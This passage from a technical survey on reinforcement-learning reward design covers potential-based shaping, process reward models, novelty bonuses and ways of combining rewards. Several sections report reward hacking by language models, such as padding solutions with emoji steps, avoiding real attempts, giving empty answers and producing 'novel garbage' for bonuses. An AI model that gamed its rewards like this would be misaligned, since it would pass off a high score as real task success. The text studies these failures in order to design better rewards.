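Discounting can also make shaping rewards mislead an agent that has only begun to learn, although the shaping still doesn't change which policy is best. With γ = 0.99 and a potential of 50, a step has to raise the potential by more than 0.5 to earn a positive shaping reward, so slow progress gets a negative one. With a potential of −50, an agent that stands still earns 0.5 a step.

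### Changing potentials and arbitrary advice

The proof still works if the potential changes during training. Devlin and Kudenko showed this in 2012 for the reward γΦ_{t+1}(s′) − Φ_t(s), in which each state keeps the potential it had when the agent arrived, so the terms cancel as before. The potential can also depend on the action, but then shaping shifts the values of different actions by different amounts. To choose the best action, the agent has to add each action's potential back to its learned value.

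This correction was central to a dispute about advice. People often find it easier to say which actions are good than to score every state. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method that turns any such advice into a potential, which the agent learns alongside the task. They claimed that if the learned potential starts at zero, the agent can ignore it when choosing actions, and the best policy stays the same.

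*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that the claim is false. When the sum cancels, the current potential is left over, not the initial one. It is no longer zero by the end of training, so an agent that ignores it may prefer a worse action. The original experiments could not reveal this because they used only good advice, such as rewarding moves right and down in a grid whose goal was at the bottom right. The paper also derived the missing correction. The corrected method kept the best policy, but good advice no longer sped up learning.

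Their replacement, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), biases the agent's choices towards the advice at the start of training and gradually reduces the bias to zero. It does not use potentials. In their experiments, agents learned faster from good advice and recovered from bad advice. The agent needs enough training time after the advice has faded to unlearn anything harmful.

These tests used small problems. Forbes and colleagues tried PIES and two potential-based methods on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which points are so rare that agents usually need a novelty bonus. All three methods converted this bonus into a form that preserves the best policy, but none did better than the plain bonus. The potential-based methods subtract all the reward they add, and PIES eventually stops adding any.

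Forbes and colleagues' method, ADOPS, changes the bonus only where it would make a worse action look at least as good as the best one, or make one of the best actions look worse. It outperformed the plain bonus. However, the ideal version of ADOPS compares actions by their exact optimal values, and an agent in training has only estimates of these, so the protection depends on how accurate the estimates are.

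Modern training software can also violate the proofs' assumptions. Many algorithms store past experience and learn from it repeatedly, so a stored shaping reward may come from a potential that has since changed. Others rescale rewards during training. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews which guarantees still hold under such practices and finds that the relationship between a shaping reward's rate of change and the stability of learning is unresolved.

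### Potentials from vision-language models

An inaccurate potential still leaves the goal unchanged, so a designer can get one from a convenient but unreliable source. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) uses vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to guide simulated robot arms. The designer writes a short description of the goal. During training, the vision-language model compares pairs of camera images and picks the one closer to that goal, and a smaller network learns to predict these choices.

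The network's output becomes the potential. Müller and Kudenko map it to the range from 0 to 0.9, below the goal reward of 1, and set it to zero in terminal states. Whenever the network changes, they recompute the shaping rewards in the stored experience.

The models were small enough to run on one graphics card, and their answers were poor. Accuracy ranged from 48% to 75% across seven tasks, and always picking the same image of the pair would have scored 49.5%. In four of the tasks, the model chose the second image at least 80% of the time, whatever the images showed.

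The agents nevertheless learned faster than with the goal reward alone in all five tasks where the answers were better than chance. They also did slightly better in the other two, opening a drawer and opening a door. An existing method that adds the network's output directly to the reward did about as well on two tasks but interfered with learning on three others, as one would expect if agents were pursuing the model's mistakes.

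Müller and Kudenko also replaced the model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate. The agents learned clearly faster once 60% of the answers were correct. Even when every answer was wrong, so that the potential pointed away from the goal, the agents learned to open the door. This is strong evidence for the theorem's practical value, though only on short tasks that the agents could sometimes solve by chance.

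### Rewards for steps of reasoning

Designers are also tempted to reward progress when they train language models to solve problems in several steps. A *process reward model* is a network that scores each step of a written solution. People can label the steps in its training data by hand, or a program can label each step by having a language model continue the solution from there and checking whether any continuation reaches the right answer. The network's scores then supplement the reward for a correct final answer.

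Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added up such scores while training a small model on mathematics. The model learned to pad its solutions with many short steps that contributed nothing, and eventually with steps that were just a single word or an emoji. Even pointless steps usually scored above zero, so adding them raised the total, as each lap did for the bicycle agent. One padded solution had a return of 146.

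Gao and colleagues tried two remedies. *Clip* subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so good steps earn nothing and bad steps lose reward. *Delta* pays each step its own score minus the score of the next step. These are the model's results on MATH, a set of competition problems:

| Training reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
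| Correct answers and summed step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answers and Clip | 30.3% |
| Correct answers and Delta | 30.7% |
| Correct answers, Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

The figure for summed scores comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because accuracy fell badly after that. Combining the remedies also beat rewarding only correct answers on nearly every measure across six models. For the model in the table, though, the gain was under one percentage point, so the remedies mostly prevented damage.

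Delta resembles potential-based shaping. Its terms cancel, leaving only the first step's score, so padding earns nothing. But potential-based shaping would add the same total to every solution, while Delta adds more to solutions whose first step scores higher. This difference matters little in practice, because the first step's score is at most 1 and a correct answer earned 5.

Process reward models inherit the guarantee of potential-based shaping only if the trainer rewards the discounted change in the score and treats the finished solution as having zero potential. Adding up the scores themselves gives no guarantee, as Gao and colleagues' model demonstrated. This distinction is easy to lose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, describes process reward models as a direct application of potential-based shaping that inherits its guarantee.

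Exact potential-based shaping has no effect under GRPO if the trainer combines each answer's rewards into one score. All the answers in a group start from the same prompt, so the shaping rewards for each answer add up to the same number, −Φ(s₀), which cancels out of the advantages. Potential-based rewards can guide the model only if the trainer gives each step its own advantage.

In *SHAPE*, Ai, Shan and colleagues (2026) divide a solution into segments at points where the model is unsure what to write next. At each point, they sample several immediate answers from the model and use the share that are correct as the potential. The change in potential over a segment then estimates that segment's advantage.

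An earlier method, Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning (MRT), used the same potential but gave each segment a bonus equal to the final result minus the potential at the segment's start. In a solution that ends correctly, a segment that starts at 0.1 gets a bonus of 0.9, while one that starts at 0.8 gets only 0.2. Ai and colleagues argue that a model could therefore gain by getting into difficulty and then recovering. Under their rule, a fall from 0.8 to 0.1 brings a penalty of at least 0.7.

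Ai and colleagues gave up the exact guarantee because a reward for correct answers alone doesn't discourage long-winded ones. Their discount factor falls from 1 to 0.9 as a segment gets longer. A very long segment that raises the potential from 0.6 to 0.7 therefore earns 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.03, compared with almost 0.1 for a very short one. On five mathematics benchmarks, three models trained this way scored 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points higher than with GRPO, and their answers were 23% to 32% shorter. MRT also shortened the answers but improved accuracy for only one of the three models.

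A different remedy is to score a solution by its lowest step score instead of the sum, as Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) do in *Stop Summation*. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and −0.4, the sum is 1.4 and the minimum is −0.4. Adding ten filler steps that score 0.5 each would raise the sum to 6.4 but wouldn't change the minimum.

Cheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model both ways. With summed scores, training collapsed by step 25 because the model learned to write high-scoring preliminary thoughts and avoid attempting the solution, where it might make mistakes. By step 80, its average on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, they report an average of 49.3%, but the five scores they list average 48.3%, the same as for a model trained only on checked final answers. The step scores did speed up learning, as the model needed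 about 30% of the training steps to reach the same accuracy on one benchmark.

Taking the minimum removes the reward for padding but encourages the model to write too few steps, since an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. After about 270 training steps, the model began to give empty or irrelevant answers such as "Thank you." The process reward model gave these high scores because it scored each step without information about whether more would follow. The benchmark results come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't include this decline.

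Checking the final answer on a tenth of the problems prevented the decline and raised the average to 53.3%. Most of this gain came from a single benchmark, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%, but combining step scores with answer checks also worked best for two other models, by 2 to 3 points. A small amount of reliable outcome reward seems to be worth adding even when step scores provide most of the training signal.

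Other teams have had less success. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports many attempts to reward steps, scoring them with language-model judges, rules that checked intermediate values, and measures of the model's uncertainty. None helped, for any of three model sizes on either of two datasets. Good steps in linear algebra differed too much from good steps in logical inference for one scoring method to cover both. Cheng and colleagues note that DeepSeek also listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts.

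### Faulty base rewards

Potential-based shaping does not change which behaviour is optimal, so it does not correct mistakes in the original reward. Suppose the designer of the two-step task adds a reward of 0.5 to the base reward each time the robot enters the state next to the goal. Stepping forward and back forever then has a return of 0.5/0.19, or about 2.63, while walking to the goal has a return of 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4. Shaping by distance adds 2 to both returns. The robot still gets a higher return by never reaching the goal, and shaping may help it learn this behaviour sooner.

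This matters because designers often add a potential-based term to a reward that already contains other kinds of guidance. *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer* (2026) trains a humanoid robot to kick a ball in several directions, partly by rewarding it for matching a recorded kick. That reward approaches zero as the robot's error grows, so it gives the robot little information about how to recover when it starts to fall. The designers added a potential-based term based on the robot's balance to provide feedback in those moments.

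The theorem covers only that term. The same reward table also includes rewards for being close to the ball and for staying upright, and either could change which policy is best. The designers had to notice for themselves that the reward for staying upright could make standing still worthwhile, and they fixed this by hand, reducing that reward to a tenth of its value until the robot touches the ball.

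*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* observes that most successful uses of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on simpler shaping rewards that lack the guarantee, and that studies reporting faster learning with potentials have mostly used grids or other small problems. These simpler rewards are easier to write because the designer doesn't need to find a potential that reflects progress through the whole task. But each one gives the agent something new to exploit, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns, so the designer has to check the trained agent's behaviour against the true reward.

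## Rewarding novelty and auxiliary tasks

To write a distance reward or a potential, a designer needs some idea of how the agent will reach the goal. When nobody knows the way, the designer can reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations and hope that it comes across the goal while exploring. The reward at step t is then

$$r_t = e_t + \beta\, i_t,$$

where e_t is the task reward, i_t is the novelty bonus (also called intrinsic reward) and β is a weight.

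### Counting visits

The simplest novelty bonus is 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has visited the current state. The first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. The bonus uses a square root because the uncertainty of an average over n observations shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the bonus is largest where the agent's estimates are least reliable. Some designers use 1/n, but Kolter and Ng proved in 2009 that such bonuses fade too fast to guarantee near-optimal learning.

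In a video game the same screen rarely appears twice, so nearly every count is zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate that similar screens share. They trained a model that assigns each screen a probability. If that probability is ρ before the model trains on the screen once more and ρ′ afterwards, the *pseudo-count* is

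$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1 - \rho')}{\rho' - \rho}.$$

A large jump in probability after the model sees a screen means that the screen was unfamiliar. If the model records frequencies and has seen a screen in 2 of 10 frames, ρ is 2/10 before the screen appears again and ρ′ is 3/11 after, and the formula gives a pseudo-count N̂ of exactly 2. The bonus was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a new screen and about 0.05 once the pseudo-count reaches 1.

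The hardest test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, whose first level has 24 rooms full of traps. Most published agents at the time scored close to zero. With the bonus, the agent learned to get through 15 rooms within 50 million frames, and one run consistently scored 6,600 points.

### Rewarding prediction errors

Another way to detect unfamiliar situations is to have a network predict what the agent will see next, and pay the agent when the prediction is wrong. Researchers call this *curiosity*. The bonus is

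$$i_t = \lVert f(s_t, a_t) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \rVert^2,$$

where φ turns a screen into a shorter list of numbers, called features, and f is the network's prediction of those features.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this bonus alone in 54 environments. With the better of two kinds of features, the agents scored more than a random player in 75% of the Atari games. In *Breakout*, hitting bricks creates patterns that are harder to predict, while losing resets the wall to a familiar one, so the agent learned to keep the ball in play. Game designers tend to put new things where they want players to go, which may explain much of this success. In a few games, such as *Ice Hockey*, the agent did worse than a random player.

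*Random network distillation* changes what the network has to predict. The designer creates a second network f with random weights and never trains it. A predictor f̂ learns to copy its output on the screens the agent sees, and the bonus is the remaining error on the current screen x:

$$i_t = \lVert \hat{f}(x) - f(x) \rVert^2.$$

The random network's output means nothing in itself. But the predictor copies it well only on screens like those it has trained on, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar screen. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, compared this bonus with curiosity and with no bonus, typically training for about two billion frames, or a year of continuous play:

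| Bonus | *Montezuma's Revenge* | *Venture* | *Private Eye* | *Gravitar* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,497 | 0 | 105 | 3,426 |
| Curiosity | 400 | 1,712 | 33 | 3,371 |
| Random network distillation | 8,152 | 1,859 | 8,666 | 3,906 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 1,188 | 69,571 | 3,351 |

Random network distillation was the first method to beat the average human at *Montezuma's Revenge* without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Its best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms. Reaching the last room requires planning, because it lies behind two locked doors and the level has six doors but only four single-use keys. The agent has to pass up easy rewards for opening nearby doors, and the novelty bonus was too small to make that worthwhile.

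### The noisy television

Curiosity scored below no bonus at all in *Montezuma's Revenge*. The explanation is a problem that researchers usually describe with a television.

A prediction can be wrong because the network has seen too few examples or because the outcome is random. More experience reduces only the first kind of error. Suppose an agent explores a maze in which one wall holds a television showing static, with every pixel randomly 0 or 1. At first the whole maze is hard to predict, so the agent moves around. As it revisits the corridors, the network learns to predict them and their bonus falls, say as 1/√n after n visits. The television's bonus stays at 0.25, because the best prediction for each pixel is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 whether the pixel is 0 or 1. From the 17th visit onwards, a corridor's bonus is lower than the television's. The agent then spends more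 time watching, finds fewer new corridors, and eventually stops exploring.

Burda and colleagues built a maze for their curiosity study with a television that the agent could control. *Montezuma's Revenge* had a similar source of unpredictability. The experimenters had set the game to randomly repeat the agent's previous action, so an agent near a doorway could not predict whether its next step would take it through, and it went back and forth between two rooms.

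According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the noisy-TV problem emerged soon after Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed prediction-error rewards in 1991. One remedy is to train the features φ to keep only information that helps identify the agent's last action. This removes static that the agent can't influence, but the problem returns if the agent has a remote control that changes what is on the screen.

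Random network distillation makes the prediction task deterministic, because the random network always gives the same output for the same screen. The agent therefore stops getting a bonus for going back and forth between two familiar rooms. Static remains a problem, since every frame is a new screen. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested agents that carried a television through a maze and could watch it at any time. The television still produced the highest bonuses under random network distillation. Adding a memory of past surprises, so that only new kinds of surprise earned a large bonus, made the television less attractive. This was the only bonus that performed better than no bonus.

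Other remedies try to separate randomness from ignorance. *How to Stay Curious* subtracts an estimate of the noise from the prediction error, so a television with an error of 0.25 and an estimated noise of 0.25 gives no reward. Getting a good estimate early enough is difficult. Hou, An and Du (2025) argue in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* that such methods first need a great deal of data, and that the noise dominates exploration in the meantime.

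Their own method rewards learning progress, an idea that also goes back to Schmidhuber. The bonus is the logarithm of the network's expected error before its latest update minus the logarithm of its error afterward. If an update halves the error in a corridor from 0.4 to 0.2, the bonus is log 2, or about 0.69. For the television, the error is 0.25 before and after, so the bonus is zero. A second network estimates the earlier error, because comparing two individual predictions could give a negative bonus even when the agent has learned something. Hou and colleagues proved that the bonus is zero exactly when the network learns nothing, assuming normally distributed noise and some further conditions. In noisy mazes and Atari games, their agents explored more and scored higher than agents trained with several rival bonuses.

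### Bonuses that fade and bonuses that don't

Even a useful novelty bonus can leave the agent with the wrong final behaviour. Suppose a robot next to its charging dock can either dock for a reward of 1 or watch a television for a constant bonus b at every step. With γ = 0.9, watching forever is worth b/(1 − 0.9) = 10b. If b = 0.25, that is 2.5, which is more than the reward for docking, so the optimal policy is never to dock, however long the robot trains.

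Now suppose the bonus for staying put is β/√n. On the nth visit, staying forever is worth less than 10β/√n, so with β = 1, docking is the better choice by the 100th visit. Doubling β raises this limit to 400 visits. A heavier weight on a fading bonus therefore lengthens training, but it doesn't change the goal as a heavy weight on a constant bonus can.

In practice, novelty bonuses don't always fade so predictably. Once agents trained with random network distillation had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often began interacting with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that these interactions stay rare in the agent's experience because they are hard to achieve, so they keep earning the bonus.

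Fading also has a drawback when there is no task reward to preserve useful behaviour after the novelty wears off. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents trained only on the novelty bonus picked up points while the objects that gave them were new, but then had no incentive to continue.

To guarantee that a bonus won't change the best policy, a designer has to subtract it later, phase it out or correct it. Forbes and colleagues traced much of the potential-based methods' trouble on *Montezuma's Revenge* to the delay before subtracting the bonus. One method subtracts all of an episode's bonuses at its last step. Because the agent heavily discounts rewards at that step, the subtraction has to be much larger than the bonuses it cancels. With γ = 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, it is about 23,000 times their discounted total. Agents trained this way never scored a point. Subtracting each bonus after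 a fixed delay worked best with a delay of one step.

Phasing the bonus out worked well at first, but scores fell sharply as it approached zero halfway through training, and they never recovered. The best method was a version of ADOPS that started with the plain bonus and phased in the correction, which gave the agent's value estimates time to become more accurate. Over 20 runs, this version significantly outperformed the plain bonus (p = 0.038).

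### Extra tasks that only train the network

A novelty bonus can distort behaviour because the agent maximises the sum of the bonus and the task reward. Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, found a way to learn from extra rewards without adding them to that sum. Their agent, UNREAL, has one network that processes what it sees, with several separate outputs. One output chooses the agent's actions and learns from the task reward. The others learn *auxiliary tasks*, which help train the shared part of the network:

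- In pixel control, the network learns which actions would most change each cell of a 20-by-20 grid laid over the image.
- In reward prediction, it sees three frames and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Half of the examples contain a reward, even if rewards are rare in the game.
- In value replay, it practises estimating future task reward from stored experience.

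The agent minimises a weighted sum of the errors,

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda_{\text{VR}} L_{\text{VR}} + \lambda_{\text{PC}} \sum_c L_{\text{PC}}^{(c)} + \lambda_{\text{RP}} L_{\text{RP}},$$

where c runs over the cells of the grid. It never acts on what it learns from pixel control. This matters in Labyrinth, the set of 3D mazes in which Jaderberg and colleagues tested it, because some of the walls shimmer and pulse. A bonus for changing pixels would give the agent a reason to stand and watch such a wall. UNREAL learns how its actions affect the image, but earns no task reward for doing so.

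On 13 Labyrinth levels, the auxiliary tasks raised the average score from 54% to 87% of an expert human's, and the agent matched the best score of the version without them after about a tenth of the experience. Training the network to reconstruct the image, another auxiliary task, sped up early learning but lowered the final score, perhaps because the network used its capacity on details irrelevant to reward.

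Tasks with separate outputs can still conflict because they share most of the network. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) warns that too much weight on pixel control could bias the shared features towards whatever changes most and indirectly draw the agent to random-looking states. Jaderberg and colleagues used weights between 0.01 and 0.1 in Labyrinth and lower ones on Atari.

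### Practising simple skills to find a rare reward

UNREAL improves what the agent learns from its experience, but the agent still has to find the task reward by itself. *Learning by Playing* (Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues, 2018) also used the auxiliary policies to explore. Its method, Scheduled Auxiliary Control (SAC-X), gives a robot arm simple rewards for things like touching a block, moving it or bringing it close to another one. Each reward has its own policy. A scheduler decides which policy controls the arm, switching every 180 steps in episodes of 360, and every policy learns from the experience they all collect.

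This arrangement avoids the problem that kept Popov and colleagues' agent holding its brick. The stacking policy's return contains only the stacking reward, so the policy loses no reward by letting go. A policy for lifting or moving the block can still be useful, because it may leave the arm in a position from which the stacking policy succeeds by chance. This is like starting some episodes partway through the task, except that the agent reaches those positions itself.

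The scheduler can pick policies at random or learn which choices lead to the task reward. The learned version averages the task reward that followed each choice over the last 50 episodes. It then picks a policy with probability proportional to exp(R/η), where R is the average for that choice. A smaller η makes it favour the best choices more strongly.

Both schedulers learned to stack two blocks in every run, even though the stacking task gave a reward only for a finished stack. The random scheduler needed about 5,000 episodes on each of 36 simulated arms. A standard algorithm without auxiliary rewards never learned to stack them. An agent that trained all the policies but acted only on the stacking one learned later and less reliably, so practising the simple skills mattered as well as learning about them. In a harder task, which required putting two blocks into a box with a lid, only the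 learned scheduler succeeded with both blocks, while the random one succeeded with one.

Riedmiller and colleagues trained a real robot arm to lift a block in about ten hours, and it then succeeded in all of about 50 trials. They had first reduced its controls from nine dimensions to four, because learning would otherwise have taken several days. They also had to choose auxiliary rewards that brought the arm into contact with the right objects. A badly chosen auxiliary reward would waste practice time, but it would not change the stacking policy's objective.

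### Novelty bonuses for language models

Exploration is also a problem for language models, because GRPO can strengthen only the kinds of answers that a model already writes. The model's answers tend to become more alike during training, which leaves fewer differences to compare within a group. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists many attempts to counter this, including rewards for uncertainty, for rarely seen final answers and for high error under random network distillation.

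*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) avoids the extra networks that distillation needs by using the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while writing. In a version that Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, tested, φ is the average hidden state over an answer, and the bonus is

$$\sqrt{\phi^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \phi}, \qquad \Sigma = I + \sum_i \phi_i \phi_i^{\top},$$

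where I is the identity matrix and the sum runs over earlier correct answers. If every answer belonged to one of a fixed list of types, and φ were 1 for that type and 0 for the rest, this would equal 1/√(1 + n). The formula therefore extends the count-based bonus to answers that never repeat exactly.

A language model can always write something unfamiliar, so it can earn a novelty bonus by generating noise, a version of the noisy-television problem. When Punjwani and Goldblum gave a novelty bonus for every answer, training became unstable because the model could raise its reward with "novel garbage". *CDE* (2025), which rewards answers to which the model itself assigns low probability, guards against this by capping the bonus at a fraction of the task reward. A more common safeguard is to give the bonus only for correct answers.

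That rule is not enough under GRPO if the trainer adds the bonus before computing advantages. Suppose two of four answers are correct, giving rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If one correct answer is unusual and gets a bonus of 3, the rewards become 4, 1, 0 and 0. The ordinary correct answer is now below the mean of 1.25, so its advantage falls to −0.15 and training makes it less likely. *ExTra* (2026) adds the bonus after computing the advantages, which keeps the ordinary correct answer's advantage at +1.

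The reference point for novelty also matters. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) rewards correct answers that contain words to which a frozen copy of the starting model assigns low probability. The frozen copy keeps the target stable, but the bonus does not fade as the trained model becomes more likely to produce such answers. To limit the bonus, the trainer compares each correct answer with the others in its group and cuts off differences beyond two standard deviations. In small trials, rewards for general uncertainty were less stable, and one family of them ended below the baseline.

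Tasks such as open-ended writing have no single correct answer, so the trainer can't make a diversity bonus conditional on correctness. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) rescales its diversity bonus and weights it by 0.1, so an answer two standard deviations more unusual than average gains 0.2. The low weight limits the bonus's influence but doesn't distinguish useful variety from useless variety.

Punjwani and Goldblum found that a bonus can do harm even when the model earns it only for correct answers. They trained three small models on mathematics with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. These are the average accuracies on five benchmarks:

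| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% | 61.1% | 28.0% |
| Correctness reward | 45.6% | 62.6% | 29.6% |
| Correctness reward and novelty bonus | 45.1% | 62.2% | 29.2% |
| Separate explorer, one round | 48.9% | 64.7% | 32.2% |
| Separate explorers, several rounds | 51.8% | 66.5% | 34.8% |

Directly adding the bonus lowered mathematics scores by about half a percentage point. It also left the models modestly below their starting level on tests of other abilities, such as general knowledge and following instructions. A reward for correct mathematics doesn't measure these abilities, so it provides no training signal to restore them.

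Their remedy gives exploration to a separate policy, as SAC-X does. An *explorer* trains with the novelty bonus. A program then discards the explorer's wrong, overlong and repetitive answers and keeps the shortest remaining answer to each problem, up to 500 in all. A *student*, which starts from the same model as the explorer, learns to imitate these answers and then trains on correctness alone. With the same total number of reinforcement-learning steps, one round of this procedure beat ordinary training that ran four times as long.

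The student needs both the filter and its own training. When either was removed, Qwen3-1.7B scored just under 50% on the AIME 2024 competition, slightly below ordinary training, compared with 52.8% for the full method. The filter matters because nearly all the extra variety in the explorers' answers consists of different mistakes. Each AIME problem has only one correct answer, but an explorer gave an average of 12.6 different final answers per problem with a bonus weight of 0.5, and 23.6 with a weight of 2.

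## Combining the parts: weights, gates and constraints

A novelty bonus enters the reward with a weight, and the wrong weight can leave the agent in front of a television. Designers face the same problem with every other component. They also have to choose a rule that turns the components into one objective. These are the common rules for two components, r₁ and r₂:

| Rule | What the agent maximises |
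|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ |
| Product | r₁ × r₂ |
| Gate | r₁, plus r₂ if r₁ reaches a threshold t |
| Strict priority order | r₁, with r₂ only breaking ties |
| Constraint | r₁, as long as r₂ averages at least d |

The rules differ mainly in how far they allow *compensation*, which means making up for failure on one component by scoring more on another. A weighted sum allows it without limit, and the weights determine how much more the agent must score on one component to offset a given loss on another.

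### A weight is not an importance

Designers use weighted sums because they are simple and each component gives the agent feedback even while the others stay at zero, but the weights are easy to misinterpret.

A component's influence on a weighted sum of rewards depends on its weight multiplied by its spread. If a language model's helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 3 and its tone scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, both with a weight of 1, a typical answer differs from the average by about 3 points in helpfulness and 0.3 in tone. Helpfulness therefore changes the sum ten times as much. The average size of the scores doesn't matter, because adding 100 to every tone score would raise every total by 100 and leave the ranking of the answers unchanged.

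Li, Xu and colleagues corrected for this in *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), where they trained a model on one reward for covering the right topics and another for length. They measured each reward's standard deviation σ on about 5% of the training data and set its initial weight to 1/σ. They then doubled the weight of the topic reward, which they cared about more, and rescaled the weights to add up to 1. In the example above, the same method, with helpfulness's weight doubled, gives helpfulness a weight of 0.17 and tone a weight of 0.83. Helpfulness then has twice the influence of tone despite its smaller weight, because 0.17 × 3 is about 0.5 and 0.83 × 0.3 is about 0.25. These weights can go out of date if the spread of scores changes during training. Once every answer earns the same score on a reward, that reward has no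 influence at any weight.

After equalising the spreads, a designer must still decide how much each component should matter. Knox and colleagues point out that the penalties for breaking traffic law include fines, hours lost to courts and time in prison, which have no obvious common unit. They suggest expressing everything in money. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Few designers are so systematic. Researchers from eight publications on driving described their reward design to Knox and colleagues, and all of them had adjusted a weighted sum by trial and error until the car drove acceptably.

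### What a weighted sum cannot choose

Suppose an agent can achieve three outcomes, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two reward components. A designer who needs some of both components wants (4, 4). With weights w and 1 − w, the weighted sums are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so no w between 0 and 1 makes (4, 4) the best outcome. If the third outcome were (6, 6), any w between 0.4 and 0.6 would select it.

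All three outcomes lie on the *Pareto front*, the set of outcomes where the agent can't improve one component without making another worse. An outcome of (3, 3) would not, because (4, 4) is better on both components. Maximizing a weighted sum with positive weights always selects a point on the front, but never one in a dent, such as (4, 4). Changing the weights makes the agent jump from one extreme to the other.

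Potential-based shaping does not change the Pareto front. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2017) proved this for single agents and for groups of agents in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. A designer can therefore add this kind of shaping before deciding how to trade off the objectives.

Some designers postpone the trade-off until after training. Multi-objective algorithms learn a set of policies, and the designer chooses among them once the weights are known. Knox and colleagues suggest this for driving, where the cost of fuel changes from week to week.

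Adding and averaging can also hide a difference within a single component. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops halfway to the destination with one that completes half its trips and never starts the others. Both cars average 50% progress, but the researchers would much rather use the second. A reward for both reaching the destination and avoiding a collision has the same difficulty, since no sum of the two measures makes both necessary.

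### Products

Multiplying the components makes the whole reward zero if any one of them is zero. Scores of (10, 0) and (0, 10) both give 0, while (4, 4) gives 16. The units of each component also don't affect the ranking, since multiplying one component by 10 multiplies every total by 10. The components must not be negative, however, because two negative scores would multiply to a positive reward.

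*LANG* (2026) uses the all-or-nothing version to train a model to reason in several languages. An answer earns the reward only if it is correct, follows the format and stays in the language of the question.

Rewarding only answers that meet every requirement makes the reward sparser. Suppose a model meets each of three requirements 20% of the time, independently. It meets all three in only 0.8% of answers, so a group of 16 answers has no success about 88% of the time, and GRPO gets no training signal from the question. A sum would still give an answer that meets two requirements a higher reward than one that meets none.

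### Gates and a reward for short answers

A gate is a compromise. The agent always earns r₁, but it earns r₂ only when r₁ is high enough:

$$R = r_1 + \begin{cases} w\,r_2 & \text{if } r_1 \ge t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, tested whether this works better than adjusting a weight. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a language model, on competition mathematics for 500 steps. A correct answer earned 1, and an answer of at most 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words) earned a length reward w. In the gated version, only correct answers could earn the length reward:

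| Answer | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1 + w | 1 + w |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | w | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

With w = 1 and no gate, a short wrong answer earns as much as a long correct one. Lowering w seems the natural remedy. Liu and colleagues tried this with GRPO and with their own variant, GDPO, which normalises each component separately before adding them. These are the results on AIME 2024, where "too long" means over 4,000 tokens:

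| Length reward | w | Correct (GRPO) | Too long (GRPO) | Correct (GDPO) | Too long (GDPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | 55.4% | 85.6% | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| No gate | 1.0 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| No gate | 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| No gate | 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |
| Gate | 1.0 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| Gate | 0.5 | 56.5% | 43.8% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
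| Gate | 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

Halving the weight hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit, while adding the gate at full weight changed the model's behaviour much more. Without the gate, accuracy stayed below the untrained model's at every weight. The gate also made the weight more useful as a control. With the gate, lowering w from 1.0 to 0.25 under GRPO steadily raised the share of long answers from 29.2% to 51.2%.

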